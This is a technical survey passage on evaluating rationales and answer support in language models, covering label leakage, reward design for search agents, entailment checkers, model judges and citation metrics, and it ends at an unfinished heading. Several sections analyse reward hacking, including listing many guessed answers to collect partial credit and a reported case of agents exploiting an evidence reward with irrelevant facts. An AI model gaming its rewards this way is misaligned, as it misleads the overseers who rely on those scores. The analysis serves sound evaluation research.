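Researchers who evaluate explanations treat the same match as a defect, which they call label leakage (the "label" is the recorded answer). They often grade a rationale by how much it helps a second model predict the label. A rationale that only says "The answer is True" would score as high as any rationale could, even though it gives no reason for the answer.

Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, studied explanations that crowdworkers had written for multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. Raters judged that the explanation gave away the answer for 43.3% of 120 questions in the CoS-E dataset and 83.3% in ECQA. Other raters, who saw only the explanation and the options, picked the right answer for 43% of 100 questions in CoS-E and 78% in ECQA. A third dataset, QuaRTz, instead comes with general statements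 that don't reveal the answer.

Revealing the answer doesn't make an explanation bad for a human reader. Raters found useful background knowledge in 85.8% of the ECQA explanations, most of which also leaked, and a good explanation often names its conclusion. But in CoS-E, whether an explanation leaked said very little about whether it explained anything. One of the researchers sorted all 1,221 explanations in part of the dataset:

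| | Gives background knowledge | Gives none |
|---|---|---|
| Reveals the answer | 82 | 547 |
| Doesn't reveal the answer | 59 | 533 |

Background knowledge appeared in 13% of the explanations that revealed the answer and 10% of those that didn't. People wrote these explanations, so the proportions may differ for a language model. An explanation can also reveal the answer without containing the exact string. For example, "discount shop retail shop" gives away "discount store", but a string search would miss it.

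Some of the other examples show that a string search on explanations can accept wrong answers and reject right ones. ECQA's explanations include why each wrong option is wrong, so they name those options too. One question asks what you wait alongside in a reception area, and the answer is "people". The explanation includes "You cant wait along with a motel, hotel, chair or a hospital", so the search would also accept "motel", "chair" and "hospital". In QuaRTz, a question asks whether a box of feathers would be lighter or heavier than a box of bricks. The accompanying statement, that a denser substance is heavier than the same volume of a less dense one, supports "lighter" but contains only "heavier".

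Counting the answer as evidence for itself can also make a model's reasoning look more human than it is. In *A Framework for Rationale Extraction for Deep QA models*, Ramnath, Nema and colleagues (2021) studied older systems that copy their answers from a passage. They ranked the passage's words by importance to the model's answer, then removed them in that order until the answer changed. They called the removed words the model's "rationale" and compared them with words that people had marked as important. For BERT, 94.9% of the words in the rationale were also in the human version. Excluding the answer itself, the figure was 22.8%.

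### How RORA discounts a leaked answer

Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, designed a score that gives a rationale credit for new information but not for restating the answer. It builds on the usual way of grading rationales:

score = average of [log p(y | x, r) − log p(y | x)]

Here x is the question, r the rationale and y the right answer. The first term is the log of the probability that a model gives the right answer when it has the rationale, and the second is the same without it. RORA changes how the model in the first term learns:

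1. A small model tries to predict the answer from the rationale alone. It is too simple to reason, so it relies on giveaways such as the word "True". RORA marks the words that affect its predictions most.
2. Another model rewrites the marked words, once as if the answer were "True" and once as if it were "False". The recorded answer stays the same in both versions, so the rewritten words no longer reliably predict it.
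3. The model that will do the grading trains on all the versions. A penalty discourages it from using anything that predicts the answer in one version but not in another.
4. RORA calculates the score with this model and the original rationales.

Jiang and colleagues tested RORA on true/false questions, such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. The table compares RORA with the same kind of score computed without the first three steps. Each score is an average for one type of rationale over the whole test set.

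| Type of rationale | Example | Contains "True"? | Score without correction | RORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | He is a person, and people can ride horses. | No | 0.121 | 0.115 |
| Facts and answer | The same facts, then "The answer is True." | Yes | 0.673 | 0.119 |
| Question restated | Chuck Norris could ride a horse. | No | 0.505 | 0.043 |
| Answer only | The answer is True. | Yes | 0.673 | 0.038 |

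Without the correction, the bare answer scores more than five times as high as the facts. With the correction, the facts score about three times as high as the bare answer, and adding the answer to the facts barely changes their score. An inclusion test on the Chuck Norris examples would pass "The answer is True" and reject the facts.

RORA also ranked rationales from four language models in the same order as human raters did. For individual rationales, its correlation with the raters was only 0.36, so RORA is better suited to comparing systems than to checking one response. Jiang and colleagues point out that RORA doesn't directly check whether a rationale is factual. A rationale containing an invented fact that points to the right answer could still score well.

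### AutoRefine rewards the match

This matters more when a developer trains a model to produce matches. In reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at a task, a program gives each one a score called a reward, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. *Search and Refine During Think* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) used an inclusion test in the reward for a search system called AutoRefine. The model writes a search query, receives three documents and summarises the useful parts. It can repeat these steps several times before answering.

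Let a be the model's answer, g the gold answer and S all the summaries from one attempt joined together. The reward is

- F1(a, g), if the answer shares at least one word with the gold answer
- 0.1, if it shares none but S contains every word of the gold answer
- 0 otherwise

The 0.1 is meant to encourage the model to pick out relevant information even when it gets the answer wrong. But the program doesn't compare the summaries with the documents. The formula also treats the gold answer as a set of words, so taken literally it would match "South Carolina" to a summary that mentions North Carolina and South Dakota.

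One of the paper's examples shows how a match can arise by accident. The question is who was the father of the father of modern experimental psychology, and the answer is Maximilian Wundt, whose son Wilhelm founded the field. The first search returns an article with the son's full name, Wilhelm Maximilian Wundt, which contains the gold answer. A summary that copied it would therefore earn the 0.1 without identifying the father. Two other systems answered "Wilhelm Wundt". That answer is wrong, but it would earn 0.5 under AutoRefine's formula because one of its two words is right.

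The reward did improve the system's answers. Shi and colleagues trained it with and without the 0.1, and also without the summaries. The table gives average accuracy on seven question-answering datasets for two versions of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B:

| Training | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Full AutoRefine | 0.405 | 0.396 |
| Without the 0.1 reward | 0.376 | 0.360 |
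| Without the reward or the summaries | 0.312 | 0.333 |

For the base version, the reward added 2.9 percentage points and the summaries added another 6.4. Both gains are in exact match on the final answer, so a model can't raise them directly by putting extra names in its summaries.

The evidence about the summaries themselves is weaker. Shi and colleagues report that the reward improved the summaries' success rate by roughly 20%, but they counted a summary as successful if it contained the gold answer. Training had rewarded almost exactly that, so we should expect a higher rate whether or not the summaries became more faithful to the documents.

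### Earning the reward with a list of guesses

The easiest way to exploit the 0.1 would be to put many possible answers in the summary. Suppose a question asks in which month a treaty was signed, and the model's best guess has a 30% chance of being right. If the summary mentions only that guess, the expected reward is 0.30. If it lists all twelve months, it always contains the gold answer, so the model also earns 0.1 in the 70% of cases where its answer is wrong:

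0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 0.1 = 0.37

In general, if p₁ is the chance that the model's answer is right, p₂ to pₙ are the chances for the other candidates it lists, and λ is the partial reward, the expected reward is

p₁ + λ(p₂ + … + pₙ)

This assumes each answer is a single word, so F1 is either 0 or 1. Every plausible candidate adds to the sum, and the formula has no penalty for wrong ones.

A reward of 0.1 sounds too small to matter, but its effect depends on the other attempts. AutoRefine makes five attempts at each question and adjusts each reward r:

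advantage = (r − mean of the five rewards) / their standard deviation

A positive advantage makes an attempt more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. Here are three possible sets of rewards:

| Rewards for the five attempts | Advantage of the correct answer | Advantage of the attempt with the 0.1 reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2.0 | none received it |
| 0.1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | none correct | 2.0 |
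| 1, 0.1, 0, 0, 0 | 2.0 | −0.3 |

If all five answers are wrong and only one summary contains the gold answer, training reinforces that attempt as strongly as it would reinforce a lone correct answer. If another attempt is correct, the same 0.1 reward is below average, and training discourages the attempt that received it. Training would therefore reinforce lists of guesses mainly on questions that the model can't yet answer.

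This doesn't mean that AutoRefine learned to write lists. Training can reinforce listing only after the model has tried it, and a cluttered summary might lead to worse answers. Shi and colleagues also found that after enough training, the summaries contained the gold answer about as often as the search results did. If the model had been adding many lucky guesses, the summaries would probably have contained it more often. The summaries' length of only 100 to 200 tokens is weaker evidence, because all twelve months would easily fit.

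### Rewards that look at the documents

*SIGHT* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a similar reward but doubled the partial credit to 0.2. The model writes evidence notes after each search, and it earns the 0.2 if its final answer is wrong but the notes contain the gold answer. Again, the notes are not checked against the documents. In the earlier example, listing all twelve months in the notes would raise the expected reward from 0.30 to 0.44, ignoring a small bonus for searching.

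The reward also seems to have helped less than in AutoRefine. Average accuracy was 37.3% with it and 36.5% without. When Zhong and colleagues removed the notes as well, accuracy was 36.9%, slightly higher than with unrewarded notes. Differences this small could come from chance variation between training runs.

In OThink-SRR1, the list of months would earn nothing by itself. The model gets a bonus of 0.3 if its last summary contains the gold answer, but only if the last retrieved document contains it too. The full reward is:

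| Last document contains the gold answer | Last summary contains it | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 + F1 + up to 0.2 for few searches |
| Yes | No | 0.1 + 0.2 + up to 0.2 for few searches |
| No | Yes or no | 0.1 |

This rule has a different loophole. A summary that copies the whole document contains the gold answer whenever the document does, and the formula doesn't penalise long summaries. The model also gets credit for its answer only in the first row, where there is a match. A completely wrong answer can score 0.8 in that row, while a correct answer that the model remembered or calculated scores 0.1 if the last document doesn't contain it.

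*SEEDS* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) goes further and excludes the model's own writing from the match. Its agent sees short previews of the search results and decides which documents to open. During training, a version trained on Natural Questions received a reward of 0.15 for each new document it opened that contained the gold answer, and lost 0.05 for each one that didn't. The program that calculates this reward checks only text inserted by the search environment, so nothing the model writes, including a list of guesses or a copied document, can count as retrieved evidence.

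Liu and colleagues acknowledge that, with string matching, the agent can still earn the bonus by opening a document that mentions the answer for an unrelated reason. For HotpotQA, whose questions need two articles, they instead checked for the articles that human annotators had marked as evidence. The agent could then earn credit for an article that supplies a necessary step but doesn't contain the final answer.

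They also used string matching to select examples for training before reinforcement learning. They kept a larger model's attempt at a question if the model answered correctly or if the gold answer appeared in the text it had seen, then replaced the final answer with the gold one. Some of these examples may therefore teach the agent to give an answer that the documents mention but don't support.

### Paying for cited support

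In *SEEDS*, the program ignores what the model writes when it calculates the bonus. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, instead check what the model writes against the web pages it cites. Before training, a language model splits each question into single facts that involve unnamed people, places or things. For each attempt, a fact counts only if it meets three conditions:

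- The final response names everything that the fact involves.
- A model judge finds that the text of the cited pages fully supports the fact.
- The fact connects to the final answer, either directly or through other supported facts.

The response can cite at most 20 pages, which stops an agent from raising its score by citing everything it has seen. If C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and E is the share of facts that count, divided by the highest share in the same group of attempts, the reward is

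0.7 × C + 0.3 × C × E

A correct answer earns between 0.7 and 1, depending on its evidence. A wrong answer earns nothing, however many candidates the response lists.

The researchers also trained agents with parts of this reward changed. These are the percentages of correct answers on four sets of difficult search questions, for a model with 4 billion parameters:

| Reward | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | xbench-DeepSearch | GAIA |
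|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 14.7 | 17.5 | 41.3 | 41.1 |
| Full evidence reward | 17.5 | 24.7 | 54.0 | 50.2 |
| No check that facts connect to the answer | 15.1 | 20.8 | 47.7 | 44.0 |
| Evidence reward for wrong answers too | 13.3 | 14.0 | 40.3 | 40.8 |

In the third row, agents exploited a reward for evidence, although that reward wasn't an inclusion test. Zhang and colleagues report that without the connection check, the agents learned to find things that fitted individual facts but had nothing to do with the final answer. This happened even though the judge had confirmed that the cited pages supported each fact.

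The last row seems to conflict with AutoRefine, where partial credit for wrong answers improved accuracy. Here, partial credit made the agent worse than rewarding only correct answers did. The researchers attribute this to groups with few correct attempts, where some wrong attempts get a positive advantage, as in the calculation for AutoRefine. The outcomes may differ partly because AutoRefine gives partial credit only if the gold answer appears somewhere, while the evidence reward has no such requirement. An agent could therefore earn the evidence reward by building a well-cited case for the wrong answer.

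Even the full version depends on the judge. When people reviewed 164 of its decisions about whether the cited pages supported a fact, they agreed with 95.1% of them. All 164 decisions were about output from an agent that had not yet been through reinforcement learning, so the figure doesn't show how accurate the judge is after an agent has been trained to satisfy it.

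## Do entailment models and model judges assess support better?

Entailment models and model judges usually assess support better than string matching because they compare the meaning of a claim with the evidence. They can accept a paraphrase and reject a passage that only mentions the answer. On Joren and colleagues' 115 contexts, the inclusion test made 22 errors, the entailment model 20 and the best model judge 8. Still, in tests from October and November 2026, these checkers accepted 13% to 34% of the claims that human annotators had marked as unsupported.

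### From an answer to a score

An answer such as "1869" isn't true or false by itself, so a checker needs a full statement to compare with the passage. Most methods take four steps:

1. Combine the question and the answer into a full statement.
2. Split a long answer into claims that each make one point.
3. Decide whether the evidence supports each claim.
4. Average the results.

If the answer makes n claims, and vᵢ is 1 if the evidence supports claim i and 0 otherwise, then

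score = (v₁ + … + vₙ) / n

Suppose the passage reads: "Work on the Suez Canal began in 1859 and took ten years. Ferdinand de Lesseps ran the company that built it. The canal joins the Mediterranean and the Red Sea." Someone asks when workers finished the canal and who was in charge. A model answers: "They finished in 1869, with Ferdinand de Lesseps in charge. They had started digging at the Red Sea."

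| Claim | String to search for | In the passage? | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers finished the Suez Canal in 1869. | "1869" | No | Yes, 1859 plus ten years |
| Ferdinand de Lesseps was in charge. | "Ferdinand de Lesseps" | Yes | Yes |
| Workers started digging at the Red Sea. | "Red Sea" | Yes | No, the passage doesn't say where they started |

The inclusion test scores the whole answer 0 because the passage doesn't contain it word for word. Searching for one string per claim gives 2/3. A perfect checker also gives 2/3, but its results differ from the string search's on two of the three claims.

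A stricter rule accepts an answer only if the evidence supports every claim, which gives 0 here. Under this rule, a checker's errors compound. If a checker accepts 82% of supported claims and its errors are independent, it will accept only 37% of fully supported answers that make five claims (0.82⁵).

### Two kinds of checker

An entailment model takes two texts and estimates the probability that the first implies the second. Many also estimate the probability that the first contradicts the second, or that it does neither. To check an answer, a program supplies the evidence as the first text and a claim from the answer as the second, and accepts the claim if the probability of entailment is above a threshold such as 0.5. *TRUE* (2022) compared several ways of checking factual consistency. Entailment models and methods that generate questions and compare the answers did best, and combining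 the two worked especially well.

*MiniCheck* (2024) adapted this approach to text written by language models. GPT-4 wrote training examples containing realistic factual errors. A model with 770 million parameters learned from these examples to check each fact in a claim and to combine information from several sentences. It matched GPT-4's accuracy at 1/400 of the cost.

A model judge gets instructions instead of special training. *Evaluation of RAG Metrics for Question Answering in the Telecom Domain* (2024) reproduces two prompts used by RAGAS, a popular evaluation tool. In the first, the judge must turn each sentence of the answer into one or more statements. In the second, it must give a short explanation and a yes/no verdict on whether the context supports each statement. The RAGAS "faithfulness" score is the share of statements that are supported.

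In 2026, several companies released a third type, the decision model. It picks from a fixed set of answers, such as "supported" and "not supported", and gives a probability without writing any text.

### Accuracy and cost in late 2026

*MiniCheck* also introduced LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that now has 29,320 test claims from 11 datasets. Each claim comes with a document and a human label. The benchmark calculates balanced accuracy for each dataset and averages the results:

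balanced accuracy = (share of supported claims accepted + share of unsupported claims rejected) / 2

A checker that accepts everything scores 50%. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reported 79.5% for a system that combines three models, equal to the best result on the public leaderboard. The top five published systems were within one percentage point of each other. *HalluGuard* (2025) had already reported 77.6% for Qwen3-32B, a general model with downloadable weights, so recent progress has been slow.

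Hobbs and Hinson, whose company sells GauntletScore, also tested its three component models separately. They don't name the models. These are the results on a sample of 2,992 claims:

| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0% |
| Decision model A | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% |
| Decision model B | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8% |
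| Frontier general model | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% |

The general model and decision model A differ by only one point in balanced accuracy but would behave very differently in use. If 10% of a system's claims were unsupported, the general model would flag 26% of all claims, and 70% of those flags would be false alarms. Decision model A would flag 16% of all claims, and 58% of those flags would be false alarms, but it would miss about a third of the unsupported claims, compared with about a fifth for the general model.

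Costs differ much more than accuracy does. Do Rosario and Atef (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, compared a decision model, Jev, with GPT-6 Astra on 495 claims from the same benchmark:

| Checker | Balanced accuracy | Unsupported claims accepted | Cost per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 73.3% | 23.2% | $0.05 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low effort | 73.8% | 14.1% | $8.93 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high effort | 74.1% | 13.1% | $10.70 |

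The sample is too small to show which is more accurate overall, but Astra accepted far fewer unsupported claims. The same version of Jev scores 78.7% on the full leaderboard, so these percentages are comparable only with each other. Do Rosario and Atef also tried passing a claim to Astra only when Jev's verdict was uncertain. This reached 74.1% at $2.92 per 1,000 claims, but sending Astra the same share of claims at random worked about as well.

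Letting a judge reason before it decides doesn't always help. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) tested a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B that reasons first. It caught 82.9% of unsupported answers but also flagged 17.3% of supported ones. When they set the threshold to flag at most 1% of supported answers, it caught only 35.4% of unsupported ones. Across the models they tested, reasoning tended to raise accuracy but lower the catch rate at that 1% limit, because it made the models more confident in their mistakes.

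Two checkers with similar accuracy can also flag different claims. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) compared GPT-4 Turbo, which scored 76.2%, with Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a successor to MiniCheck that scored 77.4%. On 5 of 14 datasets, fewer than half of the claims flagged by either checker were flagged by both. On one set of summaries, GPT-4 Turbo underestimated how often every system made unsupported claims, while two smaller MiniCheck models overestimated it. A developer who wants to report an error rate therefore needs to check a sample by hand first.

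### Word overlap again

An entailment model can learn from its training data to predict support whenever the claim's words appear in the evidence. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019) introduced a test set called HANS to detect this shortcut. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) discusses one HANS example, in which the evidence is "The judge and the president advised the scientist" and the claim is "The scientist advised the judge". Every word of the claim is in the evidence, but the claim reverses who advised whom.

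*Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) lists two other shortcuts that HANS tests for. One is to assume that the evidence implies any unbroken stretch of its words. "The nurse beside the doctor laughed" contains "the doctor laughed" but doesn't imply it. The other is to assume that the evidence implies any complete clause in it, such as "the train is late" in "If the train is late, we will miss the ferry". An inclusion test would accept both claims too.

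Older entailment models nearly always get these cases wrong. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that the 2018 model BERT, after standard training, scored 84.6% on ordinary entailment examples but only 52.4% on HANS, where guessing would give about 50%. When a claim reused the evidence's words but didn't follow from it, BERT scored 9.5%. A training method designed to remove shortcuts such as relying on shared words raised this to 54.3%, though the result varied widely between training runs.

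Later checkers still have this problem, though it is less severe. Godbole and Jia sorted claims by how many of their two-word sequences also occurred in the document. For summaries and long answers, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and three MiniCheck models caught only about half of the unsupported claims with the most overlap. All five also tended to reject supported claims that were heavily paraphrased, so they made the same two errors as word-overlap scores.

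Hobbs and Hinson's results suggest that some 2026 models still have this weakness. One of their datasets has news summaries that are mostly right but may contain one wrong detail, such as a swapped name or a wrong time. Decision model A caught only 21 of the 57 unsupported summaries. GauntletScore caught 33, partly because it checks a summary one sentence at a time. But it was stricter with paraphrases. In a dataset of heavily reworded one-sentence summaries, it accepted 65% of the supported ones, compared with 77% for decision model A.

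### Claims that the evidence doesn't mention

Many unsupported claims don't contradict the evidence. A summary of a drug trial might add a plausible explanation of how the drug works, although the trial record doesn't discuss it. An entailment model should classify such a claim as neither supported nor contradicted, but may not do so reliably.

In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) used a small entailment model to score 1,800 clinical trial summaries written by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. One annotator rated 51 of the summaries on six aspects of faithfulness. The entailment scores correlated at only 0.30 with the annotator's overall ratings (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.53). The annotator found unsupported claims to be the most serious problem, but the scores' correlation with the ratings of that aspect was −0.06, effectively zero.

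Williams argues that entailment scores measure whether a sentence is consistent with the source, not whether it comes from the source. That is true of a score that counts only contradictions, but entailment requires the source to support the sentence. The result is therefore better evidence about this small model on long clinical records than about entailment checking in general. It is also imprecise because it is based on one annotator and 51 summaries.

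Evaluation tools also define faithfulness differently. DeepEval counts only contradictions as errors. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports DeepEval scores between 0.893 and 0.902 for systems that received passages. A system that received none scored 0.978 because its answers had no passages to contradict.

RAGAS goes to the other extreme and penalises anything the context doesn't state. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) asked models three-part questions with reference material that often covered only one or two parts. He scored 20 of the responses with RAGAS, including five he had judged free of unsupported claims. All 20 scored below 1, and no cut-off separated those five from the rest. RAGAS counted advice, arithmetic on the supplied figures and even "I don't have that information" as unsupported.

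If a score below 1 counts as a failure, RAGAS agreed with Mohammadi on 15 of the 20 responses. A checker that failed every response would do equally well. His own judge, which gave a separate verdict on each part of the question, agreed with him on 19. Mohammadi doesn't consider the lower agreement a flaw in RAGAS, because RAGAS is meant to measure whether a response stays within its context. But a developer who uses it to choose between models could penalise the one that admits when evidence is missing.

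The choice of judge can matter as much as the definition. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was the judge, Mohammadi found that it handled 54% of the parts correctly, compared with 44% for Llama 3.1 8B. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged the same responses, the figures were 30% and 32%. Sonnet, the stricter judge, found many more cases where a model had answered from the material but added something, for example by turning "many job sites prohibit bots" into a flat "no".

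*Ragas* (2023), which introduced the RAGAS tool, reports that its faithfulness scores agree closely with human judgements. In *GroUSE* (2024), Muller, Loison and colleagues tested RAGAS and DeepEval on 144 small cases designed to include subtle errors. They counted a case as a success if the score was within 0.2 of the human one. With GPT-4 as the judge, both tools failed many cases, and their faithfulness results differed considerably. A tool's scores can therefore agree with human judgements across a dataset and still be wrong about individual answers.

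### Evidence spread over several passages

Some checkers can read only a few hundred words at a time. For a longer document d, the program splits it into chunks d₁ to dₖ and accepts a claim c if any single chunk supports it:

support(c, d) = largest value of support(c, dᵢ) over all i

This fails when the evidence is split across passages. In the earlier railway example, one passage says the work started in 1881 and another says it ended in 1885. Neither passage alone supports "Work lasted from 1881 to 1885".

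Godbole and Jia measured the effect of chunking by running Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B on whole documents and then on 500-word chunks. They looked at claims whose wording matched the whole document better than any one chunk. On 8 of 11 datasets, chunking changed the verdict from supported to unsupported for more than 10% of these claims. The opposite change always affected fewer than 5%.

Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti (2026, *MuninAI*) ran into the same problem with a research assistant that reads several papers before it answers. Their MiniCheck judge compared each claim with one passage at a time and found support for 54% to 63% of the claims made by the two stronger models they tested. They treat these figures as minimums, because a claim that needs two passages gets no credit. They say most of the remaining claims combine several passages rather than being invented. Their evidence is a test in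 which the assistant never cited a local paper for a reference that didn't exist, but a system can cite real papers and still make unsupported claims.

Splitting the railway claim in two would solve the problem because each passage supports one half, but splitting doesn't help when the conclusion depends on both passages. *KoBLEX* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Korean law. Article 225 of the Criminal Act sets a maximum of ten years in prison for forging an official document. Under Article 229, anyone who uses a forged one faces the same penalty as the forger. Neither article alone shows that the user faces up to ten years.

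Lee and colleagues therefore showed their judge the question, the answer and all the relevant provisions together. The judge's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.85.

### High scores for saying little

Averaging over claims measures only the claims a model makes. If the model in the Suez example had written just "Ferdinand de Lesseps was in charge", it would have scored 100% despite leaving out when the work finished.

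Santillana (2026), in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, measured this effect with Formula 1 races. Models received race data and explained decisions such as when a driver changed tyres. Because the data were complete, a program could list every fact that a good explanation should include. Precision is the share of a model's claims that the data support, and coverage is the share of the listed facts that the model states correctly. F1 combines the two:

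F1 = 2 × precision × coverage / (precision + coverage)

These are the results for explanations in Portuguese:

| Model | Precision | Coverage | F1 | Claims per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 0.89 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 5.3 |
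| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 11.7 |

In Portuguese, Grok 4.3 was slightly more precise than the other models but had the lowest F1 because its coverage was low, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the least precise and had the highest F1. Grok's coverage wasn't low in every language. In English, it covered 0.84 of the facts and had the highest F1 of the six models. The rankings by precision and by F1 differed in all three languages that Santillana tested.

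Asking the models for more detail didn't help. When Santillana told five of them to state every fact that the data supported, their average coverage in English fell from 0.60 to 0.47.

Coverage is also hard to measure elsewhere, because most questions don't come with a complete list of relevant facts. A developer can at least check whether a response answers each part of the question.

### How reliable are the human labels?

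All these accuracy figures depend on the human labels being correct. Annotators often give one label to a whole summary, and the usual rule is that a single unsupported sentence makes the summary unfaithful. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) investigated whether people apply this rule.

Five language models judged every sentence in the summaries from four benchmarks. Their verdicts were combined by averaging and by the strict rule, and both results were compared with human labels. The average correlated better with the labels for all five judges on two benchmarks, and for three of the five on the other two. For the largest judge on HaluEval, the largest benchmark, the correlation was 0.47 for the average and 0.39 for the strict rule. Annotators therefore seem to accept some summaries because most of the sentences are right.

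Mistakes by the judges could produce the same pattern, because a single false alarm fails a summary under the strict rule. A judge that wrongly flags 12% of supported sentences will fail 32% of faithful three-sentence summaries (1 − 0.88³). Zhang and colleagues labelled 492 sentences by hand to check this, and found that the judges' error rates were between about 10% and 29%. Their mathematical analysis shows that these rates are too low to explain the result.

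They also looked for specific mistakes in the labels by picking out summaries that annotators had called faithful but in which all five judges had flagged at least one sentence as unsupported. A person then reviewed the flagged sentences in up to 25 of these summaries per benchmark.

| Benchmark | "Faithful" summaries with a sentence flagged by all five judges | Flagged sentences confirmed as unsupported |
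|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 14% | 24 of 27 |

AggreFact-Other consists of the texts in LLM-AggreFact that have at least two sentences and don't come from the CNN news dataset. If the reviewed cases are typical, roughly 30% of the "faithful" labels in this group are wrong. Most claims in LLM-AggreFact are single sentences, so the rate for the whole benchmark could be much lower. But Zhang and colleagues found that annotators had also accepted some individual sentences that contained an unsupported detail.

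A checker loses accuracy on the benchmark when it correctly rejects one of these mislabelled texts and gains accuracy when it wrongly accepts one. Labelling errors may therefore account for part of the 20% gap between the best systems and a perfect score, and correcting them could change the ranking of systems whose scores are this close.

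## What do checks on citations add?

When a model must cite a source for each sentence, a checker can test whether that source supports the sentence. This is stricter than searching everything the model received, because a match elsewhere in the input no longer counts. In audits from 2025 and 2026, search assistants and research agents often failed this check.

Suppose passage 3 reports that workers drove the last spike of the Canadian Pacific Railway at Craigellachie, and passage 4 is about ticket prices. A model writes "Workers drove the last spike at Craigellachie" and cites passage 4. An inclusion test on all the passages finds "Craigellachie" and returns 1. A citation check compares the sentence only with passage 4 and rejects it.

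### Citation recall and citation precision

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, a benchmark that measures citation recall (how many sentences have enough support) and citation precision (how many citations are relevant). ALCE uses an entailment model to judge each sentence and citation.

Let C be the set of passages that a sentence s cites. φ(C, s) is 1 if those passages, joined together, support s, and 0 otherwise. Then

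recall(s) = 1 if s cites at least one passage and φ(C, s) = 1; otherwise 0

A citation c is irrelevant if it doesn't support the sentence alone and the other citations still support the sentence without it, that is, if φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1. For each citation,

precision(c) = 1 if recall(s) = 1 and c is not irrelevant; otherwise 0

The benchmark averages recall over sentences and precision over citations. Here is a three-sentence answer about the railway. Passage 1 says work began in 1881, and passage 2 says it ended in 1885.

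| Sentence | Passages cited | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work lasted from 1881 to 1885. | 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Workers drove the last spike at Craigellachie. | 3 and 4 | 1 | 1 and 0 |
| The railway reached the Pacific coast. | none | 0 | – |

Citation recall is 2/3 and citation precision is 3/4. Passages 1 and 2 both count as relevant because the first sentence needs both dates. Passage 4 adds nothing to passage 3, so it lowers precision. The last sentence is true, and one of the passages may support it, but it scores 0 for recall because it has no citation.

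Gao and colleagues compared these verdicts with human ones on a sample of answers. The two matched in 85.1% of cases for recall and 77.6% for precision. Precision is harder to judge because the entailment model can't detect partial support. If the first sentence also cited a passage that gave both dates, passages 1 and 2 would be marked "irrelevant", although each supports half the sentence. When the program marked a citation irrelevant, people agreed only 66.1% of the time.

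### Human and model judges at TREC

TREC, the evaluation series in which the inclusion test began, now has a track for systems that cite their sources. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) reports nearly 11,000 human judgements of 45 submissions on 36 topics. Assessors read a sentence with only the first passage it cited, because judging every citation would have cost too much, and rated the support as full (1), partial (0.5) or none (0).

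Under these rules the railway answer scores (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75 for precision and (0.5 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 0.5 for recall. The first sentence gets only half credit because the assessor never sees passage 2. The irrelevant passage 4 doesn't lower either score because it comes second.

If every sentence has a citation, precision and recall are equal, so a gap between them shows that some sentences are uncited. One submission had a precision of 0.698 and a recall of 0.445, so roughly a third of its sentences had no citation.

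GPT-4o judged the same pairs. For 6,742 of them, the assessors worked without seeing its verdict:

| Judge | Full support | Partial support | No support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human assessors | 40.8% | 24.5% | 34.7% |
| GPT-4o | 46.1% | 35.9% | 18.0% |

The assessors and GPT-4o gave the same label to 56% of the pairs. Two judges who assigned labels at random in the same proportions would agree on about 34%. On the remaining pairs, where assessors saw GPT-4o's label first, agreement was 72%, but some assessors may have deferred to that label.

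The assessors were sometimes wrong when they disagreed with GPT-4o. Another person re-judged 537 of the disagreements. Where the assessors had worked unaided, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original assessor 31% of the time. In one case, a sentence said that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated. The assessor chose "no support", although the passage gives both ages. GPT-4o also made mistakes, such as treating police and security specialists as the same thing.

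The two kinds of judge agreed much more about which systems were best. Their rankings of the submissions had a Kendall's tau above 0.79 (1 means the same order, 0 no relationship). *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with longer questions and a different judge, GPT-OSS 120B. The model's ranking of the systems was close to the assessors', but its scores for individual questions varied much more.

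### Audits of search assistants and research agents

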